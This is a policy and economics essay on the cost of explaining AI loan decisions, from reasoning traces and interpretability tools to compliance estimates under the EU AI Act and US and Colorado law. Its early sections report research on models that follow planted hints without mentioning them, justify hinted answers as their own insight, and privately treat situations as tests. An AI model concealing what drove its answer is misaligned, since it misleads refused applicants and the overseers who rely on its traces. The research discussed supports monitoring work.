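A trace is a good explanation only if it includes the facts that led to the answer. Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to the prompt. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's answer, the trace mentioned it in only 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

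Models without reasoning training seem to be worse at reporting what influenced their answers. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than the other models they tested.

Newer models vary widely in how often they follow a hint without mentioning it. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven of them on difficult science questions that each model could normally answer. They planted a wrong answer as a hint in the text around each question. They then counted how often the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose the same answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron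 3 to 38 points for GPT-5.5. The figures are rough because there were only 60 questions per model, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance.

When the hint was a puzzle that the model had to solve first, this silent copying almost disappeared for most models, probably because they could not solve the puzzle without writing out steps that showed the copying. Some models need a harder puzzle than others before they have to write out the steps. Most of the eleven had to do so when multiplying long numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly needed to.

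This is a problem for lending because the influences a regulator most wants to detect, such as a foreign name or an address in a poor district, are like the simple hints in that a model can use them without working anything out. It could act on them and write a trace about income and debt instead. Dhoot and colleagues saw something similar in OLMo 3, an open model whose developer has published versions from several stages of training. After one stage, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to argue for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight.

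The bank may also be paying for text that had no effect on the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

Traces may become less informative as models become more capable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the traces of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises that the new models need fewer output tokens for demanding tasks. This lowers the bank's bill but may also leave less of the reasoning in the trace.

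### Smaller models that reason for longer

A bank can get reasoning traces that are easier to follow by paying for more computing. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing in total.

The bank could use more computing without paying more, because Sol's tokens cost a quarter as much as Astra's. Suppose Astra reads the 5,000-token file and decides after 500 tokens of reasoning, for a total of 6 cents. Sol reads the same file for 1 cent, so it could write 5,000 tokens of reasoning, ten times as many, before it cost more than Astra. The applicant would wait longer, and the bank would have to test on its own loan files whether Sol matches Astra.

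*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), an earlier OpenAI paper, describes a related trade-off. Researchers trained a strong model to solve school mathematics problems in a way that a weaker model could check. People found the solutions easier to follow, but the model solved fewer problems than one trained only to get the right answer.

### Models built to be readable

A developer can also train a model whose workings people can follow directly. A language model consists mostly of weights, numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. In ordinary models, almost all the weights are nonzero, which makes it very hard to trace how the model reached a given result. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of the weights to zero during training. In the sparsest of these OpenAI models,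 only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

The researchers then searched for the smallest circuit, or group of connected parts, that could still do each of 20 simple tasks in computer code. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted text equally well. One model used 12 parts and 9 connections to select a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text. One part detected the opening quotation mark, another identified whether it was single or double, and a later step copied this information to the end of the text.

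Understanding a circuit this well let the researchers predict mistakes. A different circuit tracked brackets by averaging over all the preceding text, so they reasoned that a very long list would cause mistakes, and it did. A bank that understood its lending model this well could find some errors before they harmed any applicant.

Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If that multiple applied to a model like Luna, the $1,000 for a million traces would become $100,000 to $1 million, and the developer would have a much larger training bill to recover from customers. Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models (the most capable ones) this way. Reading the circuits also takes labour, about one researcher-day for each of the three they worked out by hand. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in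 Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, which helps with reading such models but does not make them cheaper to run.

Gao and colleagues suggest that a developer could spend less by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two, and limiting the sparse model to a narrow but important kind of task. Loan decisions might qualify, but they are far more complicated than closing quotation marks.

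### Reading a model's internal activity

The developer can instead leave the model as it is and read its activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. For several years the main tool for this was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into recurring patterns. Researchers label each pattern by looking at examples of it. The developer has to train one or more of these networks for every model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a set of hundreds of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, took more than a fifth of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

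The autoencoders also reproduced the model's activations poorly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that a language model running on these reconstructed activations usually performed only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing. An explanation based on the reconstructions could miss much of what the model does.

Circuit tracing also maps how the patterns affect one another as the model produces an answer. Gao and colleagues note that clean results require a separate analysis of each prompt, so every explanation takes additional labour. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, and a loan file is roughly a hundred times longer.

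Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's team also turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025).

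Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, that the older aim is still within reach because researchers can now understand most of the individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. If he is right, most of the expense of training a second network disappears. But he calls this a working hypothesis, and a bank would still have to condense what thousands of neurons do into a few reasons for a decision.

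Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into text, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It starts with two copies of the model. One learns to turn an activation into a short description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. Before this stage, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both copies are trained on summaries written by Claude. A penalty then keeps the descriptions close to the style of those summaries, so that the copies do not develop a code that people cannot read.

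Training costs depend on the size of the model and the design of the tool. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports training a related tool on four A100 graphics processors, with up to 951,000 question-answer pairs. The logit lens needs no training, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. It treats an activation from the middle of the model as if it came from the last layer and lists the words the model would be most likely to write next, but a list of 30 single words falls far short of explaining why a loan was refused.

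Using a natural language autoencoder costs money every time. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that the descriptions average 130 tokens, and there can be one for every token the model reads or writes. Describing every token in a 5,000-token file and a 2,000-token trace would take 910,000 tokens. No one sells this service at Sol's price of $10 per million tokens, but that price is a rough guide because the part that writes the descriptions is about as large as the model. At that price, the descriptions for one decision would cost $9.10, compared with 2 cents for the trace.

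Describing only some of the tokens can lower this cost. Torrielli and colleagues looked for descriptions that revealed a threat, such as a hidden instruction in a text or something the model was concealing. On three of their four datasets, describing only 5% of the tokens retained 95.8% of the success rate from describing all of them. The layout of the conversation was usually the best guide to which tokens to choose, and it costs almost nothing to check. Describing 5% of the tokens in the loan decision would cost about 46 cents.

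Another approach is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*). With 64-token stretches, the cost of explaining the loan decision would fall to about 14 cents. Averaging works well for anything that persists through a passage, but it can obscure something that appears at only one point, such as a brief change in the activations at the applicant's name.

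The descriptions are not always true. Bazzani and Mossing found that extra training with a second model as fact-checker made them substantially more accurate about the text. It did not help the tool identify what changed the answer, which is what matters most to a refused applicant. In one of their tests, the tool had to show whether a misleading hint had caused a model's mistake, and its performance hardly improved after early training, whatever changes they made. They suspect that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) supports this suspicion, since interpretability tools did no better in its tests than reading the transcript. For now, the 59-cent test of removing one document at a time addresses the applicant's question more directly than any of these tools.

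Reading a model's internals has proved more useful for auditing it before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool on Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model's internal state represented the situation as a test, but its output did not mention this. A developer audits each version this way once, so even several dollars per description would hardly matter.

### Who pays once and who pays each time

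The developer pays once to train a readable model or a tool for reading activations. If a tool costs $1 million to train and the model makes a billion decisions across all its customers, the tool adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each decision. A bank that commissioned the same tool for its own model and made 100,000 decisions would pay $10 per decision.

Banks that use open models, whose weights anyone can download, may be able to avoid this cost, because Anthropic has published trained natural language autoencoders for several popular open models. A bank would probably adapt such a model to its own files first, and Torrielli and colleagues tested whether the published autoencoders still work after this kind of change. They applied the autoencoders, without further training, to models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The secret word appeared in the autoencoders'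 descriptions at 14% to 27% of the positions in the text. In comparisons on identical text, another model's word appeared at no more than 2.8% of positions. This suggests that a bank could use a published autoencoder on its adapted model without training a new one, at least if the changes are light.

The bank pays the recurring costs. It pays the developer for every token of reasoning, whether or not anyone reads it, and pays its own staff to check the letters. If it runs an open model itself, it also pays for the computing needed to produce each description of the model's activations. With a closed model, the bank normally receives only text, so it cannot read activations unless the developer offers this as a service. Some developers also do not show customers the full reasoning trace. The bank can still test a closed model by removing documents one at a time, because this requires only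 the model's answers, but it must pay for the extra runs.

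## Official estimates of compliance cost and how earlier ones turned out

Before proposing the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission paid for a study of what the law would cost firms. Some readers of that study have since concluded that compliance would cost a developer €6,000 for one high-risk system, while others have concluded €400,000 (a high-risk system is one used for a purpose that the Act regulates more strictly, such as credit scoring). Most of the gap comes from what each reader counted. All of them counted paperwork but left out the cost of redesigning a system so that people can explain its decisions.

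### How the EU study priced the paperwork

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021) used the standard cost model, which originated in the Netherlands. The researchers worked for CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and for the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. Their client wanted to propose the law, so it had an interest in a low figure, but the researchers disclosed most of their assumptions.

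The model breaks a legal duty into activities, such as holding a meeting or filling in a form, and gives each activity a number of minutes. It multiplies the minutes by an hourly wage and adds whatever the firm has to buy:

$$\text{cost of a duty} = \frac{\text{minutes}}{60} \times \text{hourly wage} + \text{purchases and extra staff}$$

A German government table supplied standard times for easy, moderate and complex versions of each activity. The researchers used it to estimate that information provision, which means telling customers what the system does, how accurate it is and how to use it, would take 6,800 minutes. At €32 an hour, that comes to €3,627. They used the same method for the other four requirements they expected the law to contain.

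| Requirement | Minutes | Labour at €32 an hour | Purchases and extra staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5,180.5 | €2,763 | none | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | 2,231 | €1,190 | €3,200 | €4,390 |
| Information provision | 6,800 | €3,627 | none | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 1,620 | €864 | €6,900 | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | 4,750 | €2,533 | €8,200 | €10,733 |
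| All five | 20,581.5 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The minutes make up little more than a third of the total cost. Most of the rest is €12,800 a year for a fifth of a full-time employee, split between a data officer and data scientists. Renda and colleagues set the price of a typical custom-built system at €170,000, so meeting the five requirements adds 17% to that price.

They also assumed that the cost is proportional to the price of the system. This made it easy to scale the result to the whole economy, but the assumption is doubtful for small systems. It implies that a €17,000 system would need only about 34 hours of work a year, although its developer has the same list of duties as any other.

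Experts at the study's workshops objected that €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. The researchers replied that these experts came from richer economies and that an EU average was a reasonable reference point. The experts were probably right, but a higher wage raises the estimate only modestly. In 2025 the Commission itself used €40 an hour for similar work, which would raise the labour cost in the table from €10,977 to €13,721.

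The minutes are a bigger source of uncertainty. The largest item under information provision is 1,800 minutes for answering queries, which Renda and colleagues label "per month" but count only once in the annual total. If the label is right, queries cost €11,520 a year instead of €960, and information provision becomes the most expensive of the five requirements.

### The missing price of an explanation

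The study lists duties that the law might contain, including explaining an individual decision to the affected person on request and giving that person a log of how the system handled the case. The calculation has no separate entry for either duty. The closest item is 545 minutes for telling people that a system affects decisions about them, which does not cover giving reasons for those decisions.

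Renda and colleagues also give no figure for redesign, though they list "changes in system design to enable explainability and transparency" as a cost of information provision. They note that there was little academic literature on the subject and that only firms in the market could verify the cost. They leave out legal fees as well, because these vary so much.

The €3,627 therefore covers writing about a system, but a bank that refuses loans needs to do much more. The 60 working days spent preparing reasons in the earlier credit-model example would cost €14,400 at the low wage used in the study, about four times its figure for information provision. This excludes any accuracy the bank loses by switching to an interpretable model.

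### How 17% became 4%

Firms would do some of this work without a law, so an estimate of the law's cost has to subtract what they would have spent anyway, called the business-as-usual share. Nobody had measured this share for AI, so Renda and colleagues based it on a ranking of industries by how intensively they use data. They assumed that the share was half for IT, the best-prepared industry, and lower for the others in proportion to their ranking. For transport, for example, it was 5.6%.

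The researchers then assumed that other industries would fully or partly catch up with IT by 2025. In the model, a financial firm avoids about 8% of the cost in 2020 and 50% in 2025. Across the economy, the discount grows from 9% to 36%. At 36%, the cost per system falls from €29,277 to €18,629, which is 11% of the system's price. It is reasonable to expect firms to learn, but the researchers assumed the size of the discount rather than observing it in firms.

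The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) used the same figures but reached a much lower estimate. It left out robustness and accuracy, on the grounds that firms have to make sure their products work anyway, and human oversight, because that cost falls on the deployer. The three remaining requirements come to €10,780, which the Commission rounded to €10,000 and called the theoretical maximum for companies that follow standard business procedures. It then deducted about a third for business as usual, leaving €6,000 to €7,000. It described this as 4–5% of the price of a €170,000 system, though the actual share is 3.5–4.1%.

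The Commission probably subtracted some of the same savings twice. It first removed robustness and accuracy, which make up 37% of the original €29,277. That took off as much as the study's entire discount for 2025, but the Commission then applied a discount of about the same size to what was left.

Leaving human oversight out of the headline figure is easier to defend, since the Commission was calculating what developers pay. It stated the deployer's cost separately, at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each system. But a bank that buys a credit model has to pay that amount, and the headline figure omits it.

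### The dispute over €31 billion

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that campaigned against the draft law, published a far higher estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* projected that the annual cost would reach €10.9 billion by 2025. News outlets widely repeated the claim, which CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) called grossly exaggerated. CEPS was defending its own work, so neither side was neutral, but readers can check most of the argument against the study.

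Mueller's total is easy to reproduce from the higher of the two market forecasts that Renda and colleagues used. In that forecast, EU spending on AI in 2025 is €66.3 billion, and 17 per cent of that is €11.4 billion. The same calculation for each year from 2021 to 2025 gives a total of €31.3 billion.

This counts every AI system in Europe, although the strict duties apply only to high-risk systems. Renda and colleagues assumed that these make up 10% of the market. Counting only that 10% and subtracting the business-as-usual share reduces the five-year total to €2.4 billion, or €1.0 billion with the lower market forecast. CEPS was clearly right on this point. It conceded that the 10% is a guess, but a 15% share would raise the higher figure only to €3.6 billion.

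Mueller also claimed that the law would label more than a third of the economy outside finance as high-risk. CEPS answered that the law covers particular applications, not whole industries. In education, it covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, but not every piece of software a school uses.

Mueller's estimate for small firms holds up better. He wrote that a high-risk system would cost a typical small or mid-sized enterprise up to €400,000. Most of this is for a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting a firm's products. CEPS objected that its study put the setup cost at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep, and suggested that Mueller had added the two. But the study, by Renda and colleagues, also adds them, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for a firm with 100 employees and no existing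 quality system.

Mueller was wrong to call such a firm typical. A firm that already has a quality system would pay €117,750 to €174,800 to upgrade it and bring one product to market. Mueller also wrote about enterprises that deploy high-risk systems, but the duty to have a quality system falls on developers, so a small lender that buys a credit model would not pay for a quality system.

The evidence behind these amounts is thin. They come from two interviews with Koen Cobbaert, a health software expert at Philips, who described a firm launching one medical device. At a workshop, six of eleven respondents considered his figures the most realistic. The totals include outside audits of the quality system and of a separate information security system, and an outside review of the product's documentation. The Commission expected most high-risk systems to need only internal checks. Without the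 outside audits and review, Cobbaert's figures total between €124,900 and €224,900.

Renda and colleagues assumed that the law would take effect in 2022, but the high-risk rules will apply only from December 2027. The rules therefore did not require firms to spend either the €31 billion or the €2.4 billion estimated for 2021 to 2025, though firms may have spent money on preparing.

A low measured cost of compliance can also mean that firms are avoiding regulated AI altogether, as some told the researchers they might. Their customers then lose products they might have wanted, and the standard cost model doesn't count that loss.

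### The Commission's figures in 2025

By November 2025 the European Commission wanted to simplify the law and postpone the high-risk rules, so it had an interest in showing that compliance was expensive. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) concedes that there were no reliable calculations of compliance costs, because most of the rules did not yet apply. It therefore reused the 2021 figures for documentation and information provision, which total about €8,000 per system.

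One proposal was to simplify documentation for "small mid-caps", companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized. The Commission estimated that each company would save €2,000, a quarter of the €8,000, and that 1,250 companies would together save €2.5 million a year. However, it also stated that there are 38,000 such companies, and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it and that a tenth of the developers make high-risk systems. Those figures give about 520 companies and a saving of roughly €1 million a year.

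The Commission's more important estimate is that costs would be 34% higher if the rules took effect without harmonised standards. These technical standards set out in detail how developers can meet the law's requirements, and firms that follow them are presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. The Commission applied the 34% to its 2021 cost totals and calculated that delaying the rules would save firms €68 million to €204 million a year.

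The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the law early. It had 44 responses, and respondents could choose which sections to answer. A fifth expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. Taking 80% for the top group and the midpoint for the next two gives 34%, but only if the 40% who gave no figure count as expecting no increase. Among those who gave a figure, the average is about 57%.

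That does not make 57% the better forecast. The percentages imply that the question got only 15 or 30 answers, nearly half of the surveyed companies had more than 750 employees, and firms that want a delay have a reason to predict high costs. Missing standards plausibly make compliance more expensive, but the survey is too small to show by how much.

### What supervisors and assessors cost

In the same 2025 document, the Commission compared two ways of supervising AI systems built on general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, which can do many different tasks. National supervision would need at least 117 full-time staff, with ten in each of ten member states and one in each of the other seventeen. Supervision by the EU's AI Office would need 55. At €30 an hour, or €60,000 per person a year, employing 62 fewer people would save €3.7 million a year.

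The Commission was arguing for more powers for its own office, and the headcounts are assumptions. The comparison covers only staff wages for one group of systems, leaving out computers, testing equipment and the supervision of other high-risk AI such as ordinary credit models. It is still useful because it shows how much a small country saves by sharing experts. A country that needs only one specialist has nobody to fill in when that person is ill, or to examine a credit model while that person is busy with a language model.

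Some EU agencies recover their costs from the firms they supervise. Renda and colleagues considered several of them as models for the AI Act's supervisors and noted that the European Medicines Agency gets about 86% of its budget from fees and charges. If AI supervisors did the same, developers would pay for supervision as well as their own paperwork.

BSI's *Fees for Conformity Assessment* (2025) lists what developers that need an outside assessment might pay. BSI, the British standards company, was still working towards official designation as an assessor under the Act. It charges €4,356 a day to assess a system's documentation, data and models, with a minimum of three days. An assessment therefore costs at least €13,068, compared with the €3,000 to €7,500 the Commission expected in 2021. BSI also charges an application fee of €6,535 for a company with up to ten sites.

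Audits of quality systems have become more expensive too. Cobbaert's forecast is €32,550 to €65,100 per audit, or 21 to 42 days at €1,550 a day. BSI charges €2,390 a day, so the same audit would cost €50,190 to €100,380. Small firms get 15% off, and the smallest get 20%. This is one seller's list, and competition may bring prices down once more assessors enter the market, but BSI's rate is the only one of these figures that anyone has offered as an actual price.

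### An estimate for general-purpose models

Compliance looks far cheaper for the largest models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest draft rules for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment in a model. The non-profit published this estimate while EU negotiators were deciding whether to regulate such models, and used it to recommend stricter rules.

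The Future Society put the cost at roughly €824,000 for the smallest model it considered, which took an investment of about €61 million. That covered five people testing the model for three months (€362,500), an outside evaluation (about €101,000), and documentation and a quality system (€360,000). The last figure relies on Cobbaert's estimate of €330,000, which Mueller also used to argue the opposite side of the debate. The €330,000 was 40% of a small firm's profits in Mueller's example and about half a per cent of the investment in The Future Society's.

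The percentages are also low because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips, although a developer can use them for more than one model. Its reason was that frontier developers have to raise the money for the chips up front. The percentages would be higher if it had counted only the cost of each model's use of the chips. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, since both the rules and the models have changed.

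The Future Society's estimate also omits the cost of explanation. The draft required "appropriate levels" of interpretability, but the estimate covered only testing, documentation and quality management. If regulators had taken "interpretability" literally and demanded models that people can read, such as OpenAI's sparse models, the computing alone would have made compliance far more expensive.

### California's estimate and its revision

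California's official cost estimate changed when the state revised its draft rules. The state's privacy agency drafted rules that would give people the right to learn about a business's use of automated decision-making technology and to opt out of it. The same package required cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. State law required an economic assessment, which the agency commissioned from outside economists. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) put the cost to businesses at $3.5 billion in the first year. *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI*, a summary by the lawyers Hutnik, Burstein and Schneider (2024), reports an average of about $1 billion a year after that.

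Automated decisions account for less than a quarter of the first-year cost. Capitol Matrix Consulting (2024), whose analysis the California Chamber of Commerce used to oppose the rules, breaks the $3.5 billion down as follows:

| Part of the package | First-year cost |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.1 billion |
| Notices and opt-outs for automated decisions | $0.8 billion |
| Updates to existing privacy rules | $0.4 billion |
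| Risk assessments | $0.2 billion |

The $0.8 billion covers telling people in advance that a business uses such technology and letting them opt out. It doesn't cover explaining to a refused applicant why they were refused. Capitol Matrix Consulting also points out that all of these figures consist of wages and payments to contractors for work such as website programming, audits and clerical tasks. They don't include the cost of redesigning a system, and neither does the EU study.

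The Chamber's criticism went much further. CalChamber Alert's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) reports Capitol Matrix Consulting's view that job and revenue losses would be at least double the agency's estimate. It adds that AI could raise California's annual output by $400 billion by 2036, so rules that stifled a small fraction of its use would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. The arithmetic is fine, but it assumes that the rules would stifle that much AI use, which the Chamber needed to show. A notice and an opt-out may slow the use of AI in hiring or lending without affecting most of the uses that would produce the $400 billion.

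In its own analysis, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) could put a dollar value on only one benefit, avoided cybercrime. It did not price what consumers gain from knowing about automated decisions or opting out of them. Comparing total costs with total benefits is therefore useful for judging the cybersecurity audits, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the rules for automated decisions are worth their cost.

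Business groups, lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom pressed the agency to scale back the rules, LAist reported, and in May 2025 it narrowed them considerably. The state finance department's chief economist had already told the agency by letter to report revised figures if changes to the draft altered its economic impact (Mitra, 2024). The estimated ten-year cost fell from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025).

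The total cost of compliance halved because the rules now require less of fewer businesses. Compliance did not become any cheaper for a business that the rules still cover, and people the narrower rules leave out lost the corresponding rights. The official figures include the $4.89 billion saving but no value for the lost rights.

Campaigners can also choose among official numbers. CalChamber's *California Privacy Protection Agency’s Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* cites the agency as the source of a $14 billion cost estimate over ten years. A first-year cost of $3.5 billion followed by $1 billion in each of the next nine years would come to $12.5 billion, so the claim is roughly in line with the original assessment. But it is nearly three times the agency's figure for the rules it adopted, and most of the cost is unrelated to automated decisions.

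### How earlier forecasts turned out

Banks have complied with disclosure rules for decades, so there is some evidence of what such rules cost. In *The Cost of Bank Regulation* (1998), the Federal Reserve economist Gregory Elliehausen reviewed studies of banks' compliance spending and found that regulation cost small banks substantially more per unit of business than larger ones. He also stressed the difference between the total cost of a regulated activity and the extra cost caused by the rule, which is much harder to measure because banks would do some of the work anyway. The Federal Reserve wrote and enforced some of these rules, so it had little reason to overstate their burden on small banks.

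Elliehausen's first finding contradicts the EU study's assumption that compliance costs rise in proportion to the price of a system. Renda and colleagues dropped that assumption for quality systems, treating about half of most set-up and audit costs as fixed. On that basis, a firm with 50 employees and no quality system would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year, about 80% of what a firm twice its size would pay, so its cost per employee would be roughly 60% higher.

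A 2013 study cited by Renda and colleagues forecast that the GDPR would cost an average small or medium-sized firm between €3,000 and €7,200 a year. In a 2019 survey of small businesses, 51% had spent between €1,000 and €50,000 on compliance, and 18% had spent more than €50,000. The forecast was far too low for almost a fifth of the surveyed firms. It may have been about right for many of the others, but the survey's middle band is too wide to tell. The comparison is also rough because the forecast was for a yearly cost, while firms probably spent the most when they first prepared for the law.

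The best-known underestimate concerns section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that followed the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of listed companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting and an outside auditor to check the assessment. In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated that compliance would cost an average of $91,000 a year per company. The SEC started from the hours of work it expected, as the EU study did, and left out the auditor's fee.

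Two years later, Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million, 48 times the SEC's forecast. Auditors' fees for the new work made up $1.3 million of this. Without those fees, the average was still 34 times the forecast.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the SEC. The companies in the survey had average revenues of about $5 billion, while the SEC's average included thousands of much smaller ones, and the association's members wanted lighter rules. But the SEC's own survey, published in 2009, found that companies that needed an auditor's report had spent an average of $2.87 million a year before regulators reformed the rules in 2007, and $2.33 million afterwards.

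The SEC's estimate was too low mainly because it covered only the work described in the rule's text. Nobody had told managers and auditors how much evidence was enough, and both risked blame if they missed something, so they documented and tested far more controls than the SEC had expected. The 2007 reform introduced guidance to concentrate on the controls where a failure would matter most, and costs fell by 19%. Developers of high-risk AI face a similar uncertainty until harmonised standards specify how much documentation and testing will satisfy a regulator. The EU's estimate of €8,000 per system could therefore turn out much too low, even if the study correctly estimated the time needed for the work it listed.

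## Whom the law requires to explain

If a bank refuses a loan because of a model it bought, the rules in the United States, Europe and Canada mostly require the bank to explain why. They differ in how much the model's developer has to help, and in who loses out if it doesn't.

### The lender's duty under US federal law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and, since Congress amended it in 1976, has required lenders to tell applicants why they were refused. Regulation B, which implements the act, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to send an adverse action notice. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

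A bank that denies someone credit must give her the specific, main reasons. It can't just tell her that her score was too low. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her, and the bank need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough. But the bank must name every main reason, even one that seems irrelevant to her, such as the age of her car.

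Under these rules, a bank that uses a black-box model must give the applicant the same letter as a bank that uses a points table, even though the black-box model's reasons cost more to find. Lenders that receive no more than 150 applications a year may give the reasons orally, which reduces their paperwork, but they still have to find the reasons.

ECOA applies to those who take part in credit decisions, so it normally requires nothing of the software company. A 2022 commentary on JD Supra, a website for law firms' articles, points out that using someone else's model does not release the lender from its duties. If the software company won't help, the lender has to test the model from outside or buy a different one.

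The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a second explanation when the bank has used a credit report. The bank must name the credit bureau that supplied the report. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit enquiries was one of them. The applicant can then get a free copy of her report from the bureau and dispute any errors.

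The reasons the ECOA requires a lender to give for refusing an applicant can differ from the key factors behind her credit score. Suppose late payments lowered the applicant's score, but the bank refused her because her income was too low for the loan. A letter that mentioned only the late payments would satisfy the FCRA but violate Regulation B. *Circular 2023-03* (2023), from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, notes that the FCRA's notice requirements also apply outside lending, to anyone who acts against a person because of a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers.

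Under the same circular, lenders can pick reasons from the checklist on the bureau's sample form only if those reasons are specific and are the real ones. If a model refused someone because of her profession, for example, giving the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably break the rules. The CFPB's earlier *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addressed black-box models directly, stating that lenders could not use a complex model if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

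The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. It now marks its web page for the 2023 circular as archived, which is not a formal withdrawal. Neither change alters what the law requires of lenders, because the circulars only interpreted ECOA and Regulation B, which remain in force. Lenders have lost the CFPB's guidance on how the rules apply to complex models, including its warning to validate explanation methods. They can probably expect less federal pressure too, although a refused applicant can still sue under ECOA for losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages.

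### Colorado's new law

In 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a comprehensive law on AI. It would have required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law drops the old one's impact assessments and risk management programmes and relies on notices and individual rights instead.

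The law applies when a score, ranking or recommendation materially influences a decision about lending, employment, housing, insurance or a few other areas. A bank, for example, must tell people beforehand that it uses such technology, which it can do with a prominent public notice. If it refuses a loan, it has 30 days to send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and of the technology's role in it. The applicant can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the kinds and sources of personal data it used. The applicant can also have wrong data corrected and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained person reconsider the decision.

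The statute does not expressly require the bank to say why her score was low. A letter could name the system and state that its score led to the refusal without giving any reason for the score. Federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, but a rejected job applicant usually has no federal right to reasons, so what she learns will depend on the state's rules. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, those rules set out what these notices must contain.

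Lenders don't need to send a separate notice in Colorado if their federal adverse action notice includes what the state requires. They can add a sentence about the technology and instructions for applicants on exercising their rights. Most of a lender's extra cost will therefore come from correction requests and human reviews.

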